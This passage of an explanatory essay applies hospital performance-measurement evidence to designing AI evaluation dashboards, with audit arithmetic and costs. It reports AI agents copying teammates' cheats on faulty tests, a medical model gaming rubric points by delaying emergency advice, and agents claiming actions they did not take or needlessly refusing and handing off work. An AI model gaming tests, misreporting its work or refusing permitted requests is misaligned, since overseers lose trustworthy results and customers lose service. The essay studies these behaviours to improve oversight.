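| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. In another experiment, adding that sentence was enough to make 44% of lone agents cheat.

The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But seeing a cheat also showed agents a method that worked. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Honest failures also increased cheating, from none with an empty record to 14% after agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test. This is close to Bevan and Hood's account, in which providers learn both that gaming succeeds and that honesty puts them at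 a disadvantage.

The habit of cheating mostly did not carry over to fresh agents, though it might have lasted in a hospital. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A company can replace its agents with fresh copies far more easily than a hospital can replace its managers, but a shared record that still contains the cheat could restart the problem.

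Honest agents could also limit the spread of cheating by warning their teammates that the test was faulty. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was labelled as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with no such labels, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without warnings.

The 94% figure is not a general rate for AI agents. About four fifths of the agents in the experiments were copies of Luna, all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may also depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

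Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, which applies Bevan and Hood's remedy to software. Evaluators should also test agents in teams, because Luna's 7% cheating rate in solo work was a poor predictor of what it would do after seeing a teammate succeed by cheating.

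## An AI dashboard built on the hospital evidence

A dashboard for an AI system could include audits, balancing measures and random checks. How well they would work depends on how closely measuring an AI system resembles measuring a hospital.

### Where AI systems differ from hospitals

Training a model on a score can change its behaviour much more than a bonus changes that of a doctor, who can ignore a foolish indicator. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model that earned points for each item on a list of what a good answer should contain. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and recover the points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by doctors' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training.

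Copies of a model also share its faults. If one of fifty clerks misapplies the refund rules, about 2% of requests go wrong, whereas all of them may go wrong if an AI agent handles them and makes the same mistake. Such a fault is easier to find in a sample, and one correction fixes every copy, but many customers may suffer before anyone checks.

A company may replace its AI model several times a year, whereas the surgeon in the earlier example needed nine years of operations for a reliable score. The grader can change too. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which write doctors' notes from recorded visits. In that audit, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

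Even an unchanged system can get worse as its surroundings change. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems that nobody retrained or adjusted during the study. All four drifted from their performance in pre-release testing.

Other differences make AI systems easier to measure. A medical record contains mainly what staff chose to enter, but a company can log everything an agent does. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bank Nubank records the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool call, meaning each time an agent looks up or changes something in the bank's systems. These logs let a company compare what an agent told a customer with what the agent did, but they don't show what happened to the customer afterwards.

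A company can also rerun the same cases on each new version of an AI system, whereas a hospital can't repeat an operation to compare surgeons. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of an AI scribe on the same 823 cases. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%, and nearly all of the improvement came when the team switched to newer underlying models. Earlier changes to the scribe's instructions had barely improved the score, which would have been hard to tell if each version had been tested on different patients.

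Finally, a company can keep test cases out of training, while hospitals usually know what Medicare measures. This advantage fades once test results guide changes to the model, because the test is then no longer independent. Synthetic cases may also be recognisable. Doctors in the scribe study correctly identified 86% of the synthetic cases they assessed, although they also mistook more than a third of the real ones for synthetic.

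### Whether anything stands between a test and the model

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that AI is an unusual case of Goodhart's law because "nothing stands between evaluation and the model's adaptation to game it". In their account, models learn from an evaluation while it is going on, without anyone having to understand the test or devise a response. They add that a model won't ignore obvious ways to improve a score, as people often do.

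The point about people is right, but the rest is wrong about most deployed models. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while customers use it. A dashboard could show falling satisfaction for a year without changing the model's answers. The score changes the model only if someone trains on it, rewrites the model's instructions in response to it, or uses it to choose which version to release. A company can review each of those decisions.

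Abou Mrad and colleagues more usefully distinguish graders that only observe a system from graders whose scores are used to select a version or train a model. For any use, the company has to show what the scores mean. Once the scores are used for selection or training, it also has to test the changed system without relying on the same grader. Selection includes informal cases, such as a team comparing versions by their scores and keeping the best one.

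Gasser and colleagues are most nearly right about automated loops. During reinforcement learning, scores change the model without anyone reading them, and automated tools can search for higher-scoring instructions in much the same way. *CARE* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop for customer-service agents already in use. Even there, a failure counts as confirmed only after passing a review and a further check, and an audit looks for missing reviews and inconsistent denominators. People also decided to build the loop and can switch it off.

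An agent can adapt without training if it can read its own scores. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats that were listed as accepted in a shared record. A company should therefore keep its dashboard out of files and messages that its agents can see.

### What the published proposals recommend

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system affects, including in the design of the metrics. They argue from cases, such as YouTube's use of watch time as a sign that people were happy with its videos. A former YouTube engineer says this favoured conspiracy theories, because people who distrusted other media kept watching. To illustrate the use of several metrics, they describe a law firm that stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and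 adopted seven criteria, including integrity and quality of work. They don't report whether this reduced gaming.

Gasser and colleagues also want several metrics and oppose combining them into one score, because that hides trade-offs. They would give every major evaluation framework an expiry date, after which it would need revalidation. They want permanent bodies to check whether metrics still measure what they were meant to. Warning signs would include a sudden rise to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, and test scores that improve while real-world results don't.

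Their analogy is the Hubble telescope, whose main mirror passed its tests even though it had the wrong shape. The testing instrument was badly calibrated, and nobody had made an effective independent check.

Neither paper tested its recommendations. The table compares their recommendations, and the control charts used to monitor clinical AI, with the hospital evidence from earlier sections.

| Recommendation | Related clinical evidence | What remains untested |
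|---|---|---|
| Several separate metrics | Emergency visits and observation stays showed what the readmission rate left out | Whether AI companies find a larger set harder to game |
| Qualitative accounts | Staff at Bristol's children's heart unit were distressed by what was happening there | How often such accounts reveal failures that metrics miss |
| Involving affected people | Patient surveys suggested that official waiting times were too favourable | Whether people affected by a system choose better metrics |
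| Expiry dates | Medicare dropped a harmful antibiotics rule, but recorded care fell in Scotland when payments ended | How long an AI metric stays useful |
| Reviewing the metrics | Researchers traced about half of an apparent fall in readmissions to a new claim form | Whether a permanent reviewing body would do this reliably |
| Control charts | Death-rate alerts helped trigger the first investigation of Stafford Hospital | Whether alerts about AI systems come early enough to prevent harm |

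Having more metrics is not enough. England's health regulator combined about 150 indicators into a score that barely helped predict which hospitals would do badly in inspections. There is better evidence for pairing a metric with a balancing measure.

As the Scottish results showed, measurement should continue after a reward ends, so a metric's expiry date shouldn't end both the reward and the measurement. It should lead to a review, which may or may not replace the metric. Gasser and colleagues say that every metric decays under enough pressure, but England's ambulances became faster even while some trusts altered their records.

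### Hospital quality improvement applied to clinical AI

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposed that hospitals set up units to monitor AI with methods they already used to monitor care. The main one is the control chart, which plots a figure over time with limits marking the range expected from ordinary variation. A figure outside the limits suggests that something has changed. Feng and colleagues simulated a system that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. They changed the relationship between the patients' data and their later blood pressure at the thirtieth patient, and the chart raised an alarm at the thirty-fifth.

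In a hospital, if a system predicts low blood pressure and staff prevent it, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm, so a more effective system can appear less accurate. Withholding predictions for a random group of patients would solve this but raises ethical objections. A customer-service company has fewer such obstacles and could send a random 1% of conversations straight to staff, then compare how often customers in each group have to make contact again.

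Some results also arrive late. Feng and colleagues suggest using an earlier result as a warning, such as survival at five days when the system predicts survival at 30 days. Kopanitsa found that missing and late data gave early warning of trouble, while measures based on patients' outcomes lagged. That study covered one organisation and did not examine whether earlier warnings would have helped patients.

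When Feng and colleagues were writing, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required clinical algorithms to stay unchanged after approval. Manufacturers can now describe in advance the changes they plan to make and how they will test them. Monitoring has been slower to develop. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

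*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans at Stanford Health Care that specify when staff review each metric, who must act if it changes, and what that person should do. The plans address a problem raised at the NIST workshops, where participants said it was unclear what to do once monitoring had found an anomaly.

There is little evidence that any of this improves results. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that very few studies had tested continuous monitoring on medical data, and that those studies mostly used simulations or a single private dataset. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a recent review of reviews, still leaves the question of which metrics should trigger action to future research. Shah and colleagues report that the share of users' comments on their scribe that were about errors fell from 79%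 to 30% over three months, but there were only 107 comments and the study had no comparison group.

### A dashboard for a customer-service agent

The dashboard in the table is for a hypothetical company whose AI agent handles 100,000 customer conversations a month and can issue refunds and change orders. "Watching" means staff investigate changes in a metric but don't use it to train the model or choose versions. "Release" means a new version has to meet a limit on the metric before release, in tests or in a trial with a few customers. "Reward" means the company trains the model on the metric.

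| Metric | Denominator | Data source | Balancing measure | Use | Retirement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified resolutions | All conversations opened | Agent's labels, corrected by a random human check | Repeat contacts within 14 days, by any channel | Release | Redefine if it rises for six months but repeat contacts don't fall |
| Correct actions | Allowed requests for an action, such as a refund | Payment and order records | Forbidden actions | Reward | Stop rewarding when results on unseen cases stop improving, but keep measuring for a year |
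| Forbidden actions | Requests that company policy says to decline | Hidden test cases and payment records | Needless refusals | Release | Replace test cases that have guided a change |
| Needless refusals | Allowed requests, with vague answers and needless handovers counted as refusals | Hidden test cases and a random human check | Forbidden actions | Release | Replace test cases that have guided a change |
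| Serious errors | All conversations | Complaints, reversed payments, security reports and targeted human checks | Share of planted errors that monitoring catches | Watching | Keep permanently, and recount old cases if the definition changes |
| Customer satisfaction | All customers invited to answer a survey | Survey answers, shown with the response rate | Verified resolutions | Watching | Drop if it fails to predict repeat contacts over a year |
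| Failed lookups | All attempts to fetch a customer's record | System logs | Lookups per conversation | Watching | Replace when the record system changes |
| Grader disagreement | Conversations judged by both a person and the automated grader | Blind human check | Disagreement between two people | Watching | Start a new series when the grader changes |

The limits and time periods are starting points, since no study has established the best ones. Each metric would also need a named owner and an agreed response, as in Stanford's practice.

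The company rewards the agent only for correct actions, because it can check payment and order records to see whether the agent gave the customer what they were entitled to. It would still need to test the agent on cases not used in training to find out whether the agent had improved beyond the training cases.

Satisfaction is for watching only, partly because of what happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Three people rated 150 simulated customer-service conversations without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfactory and 57.3% of the whole sample, so the ratings did not indicate whether it had succeeded. Real customers might be better judges, since they eventually find out whether a refund arrived.

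An automated grader did better when it was given the task and the agent's tool calls. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% failed overall, compared with 20.0% of those the grader accepted. But when two agents were almost equally good, it picked the worse one 31% of the time. The company could use such a grader to catch a bad new version, but not to choose between two that are almost equally good.

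Graders are also better at some criteria than others. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) found that an automated grader agreed with people 76–92% of the time on objective criteria but only about 60% on qualities such as empathy and frustration. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a grader labelling summaries of support cases matched an expert better than ordinary human annotators did and worked about 15 times faster. But Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which eight grader designs were little better than chance at detecting a fact missing from a medical note. People should therefore check for what the agent left out, and do so without seeing the grader's verdict, because wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy in a study of mammograms.

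Abou Mrad and colleagues propose tracking disagreement between graders and people with a running total, as the English system does for deaths. Suppose people check 400 conversations a month and normally disagree with the grader on 32 of them. Allowing three more for ordinary variation, the company would calculate

new total = old total + disagreements this month − 35

and reset the total to zero whenever it fell below zero. If disagreements rose to 40 a month, no single month would look unusual, but the total would reach 25 after five months. With an alarm limit of 22, staff would then investigate whether the grader, the agent or the customers' requests had changed. Five months is slow, and the company could shorten the delay by checking more conversations.

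The numbers don't show why a failure happened. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes adapting the meetings in which surgeons reconstruct a bad outcome and look for its causes without blaming individuals. Staff could review two serious failures a month, using the full log and the exact version of the model involved. They could also invite affected customers to describe what happened, then consider whether any metric should have detected the failure.

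### Auditing one month's resolutions

In one month, the agent marks 80,000 conversations as resolved and hands 14,000 to staff. In another 6,000, the customer leaves the conversation before getting an answer. An auditor draws 400 of the 80,000 at random, checks them against company records, and contacts customers when the records are inconclusive. The problem was not resolved in 48 of the 400, or 12%.

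true resolutions ≈ 80,000 × (1 − 0.12) = 70,400

The standard error of the 12% is √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 400), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% range for unresolved conversations is therefore about 8.8% to 15.2%, so there were between 67,900 and 72,900 true resolutions. The dashboard would report a verified resolution rate of 70.4%, instead of 80%, of all conversations opened.

That is precise enough to show that the agent's own figure is too high, but not to track small monthly changes. If 10% were unresolved in the next month's checks, the two-point improvement would have a margin of error of 4.3 points. Measuring that change to within two points would take about 1,900 checks in each month. The company could instead combine three months of checks, which would reduce the margin on a single estimate from 3.2 points to 1.8.

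The range also assumes that the auditor judges every case correctly. If the auditor overlooked a quarter of the unresolved cases, the true share of unresolved cases would be 16%, leaving 67,200 resolutions, which is below the calculated range. Having a second person independently judge some of the conversations would help reveal such errors, though both people could make the same mistake.

Some cases may be impossible to settle. *CARE* counts inconclusive cases as neither failures nor passes but keeps them in the denominator, so its failure rate is a minimum. If the auditor had found 48 failures and another 60 cases that nobody could settle, the unresolved share of the sample would be between 12% and 27%. The estimate of true resolutions would range from 58,400 to 70,400, before allowing for sampling error.

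The auditor should also check a random sample of the 20,000 conversations that the agent did not mark as resolved. If the agent should have handled 30 of 200 sampled requests, about 3,000 customers had needless trouble that month, with a 95% range of roughly 2,000 to 4,000.

### Gaming that the dashboard would catch

Suppose the company starts counting more silent customers as satisfied, and the agent marks 90,000 conversations as resolved without solving any more problems. The auditor would then expect to find about 87 unresolved cases in a sample of 400, and the estimate would stay at about 70,400, so the company would gain nothing from the looser label.

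Handing difficult customers to staff wouldn't help either. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can usually raise satisfaction with its AI agent this way. But if the agent had been solving half of its 10,000 hardest conversations and now passed them all on, verified resolutions would fall by 5,000. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) points out that an agent can also reduce false statements by answering less, asking more questions or handing conversations to staff. The measure of needless refusals would detect much of this.

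Some handovers are correct, and graders need a way to record those. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) distinguishes failures from appropriate transfers and from requests that the agent correctly said it couldn't resolve. Its grader also checks whether the agent claimed to have done something without making the necessary tool call. On this dashboard, payment records would show the same fault.

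### Gaming and failures that it would miss

The random check would often miss rare harm. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a serious error, a sample of 400 would have a 4% chance of including any. Complaints, payment records and targeted checks would find some of these errors, but would miss cases where a customer believed a wrong answer and never learned that it was wrong.

The denominator also leaves out customers who give up before opening a conversation, as some would if the company hid its chat button or made the agent tiresome to use. A survey of all customers, including those who never contacted the company, would give a better idea of how many had an unsolved problem.

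The company also writes the policy that defines which requests are allowed. An agent that strictly enforced an unfair refund policy could do well on every metric except satisfaction. Customers or consumer groups would have to challenge the policy, which is a practical reason to involve the people affected, as Thomas and Uminsky recommend.

An outside auditor could find altered labels or missing logs, but managers could still ignore accurate results. The hidden test cases could also give misleading results if the model recognised them.

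### What it would cost

People would check 900 conversations a month: 400 marked as resolved, 200 of the others, and 300 chosen because they looked risky. At 15 minutes each, this would take 225 hours. Second opinions on 100 conversations would add 25 hours, and the two case reviews would add 10 if five people spent an hour on each. At an assumed $40 an hour, the 260 hours would cost $10,400.

Bodhwani and colleagues put automated grading at a few cents per conversation. At three cents each, grading all 100,000 conversations would cost $3,000. Shah and colleagues spent about $3,600 testing each new version of the medical scribe. If testing this agent cost the same and the company released one version a month, the total would be $17,000, or 17 cents per conversation.

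At Intercom's price of $0.99 per resolution, the company would pay $79,200 for the 80,000 conversations marked as resolved. About $9,500 of that would be for the 9,600 conversations estimated from the audit to be unresolved. The audit of 400 conversations would cost $4,000, so it could save more than it cost if the supplier agreed to charge only for verified resolutions.

These figures leave out the cost of building the system. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing and checking the criteria for the medical scribe, at about $29.50 per set. A language model produced similar sets for about two cents each, but someone would still have to confirm that they measured the right things.

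Small companies would find the checks much harder to afford. An audit's precision depends mainly on sample size, so a business with 2,000 conversations a month would need almost as many checks for the same margin of error. The same 260 hours of staff time would cost it $5.20 per conversation. It could combine smaller samples from several months, though it would then find problems later, or it could share an auditor with other customers of the same supplier.
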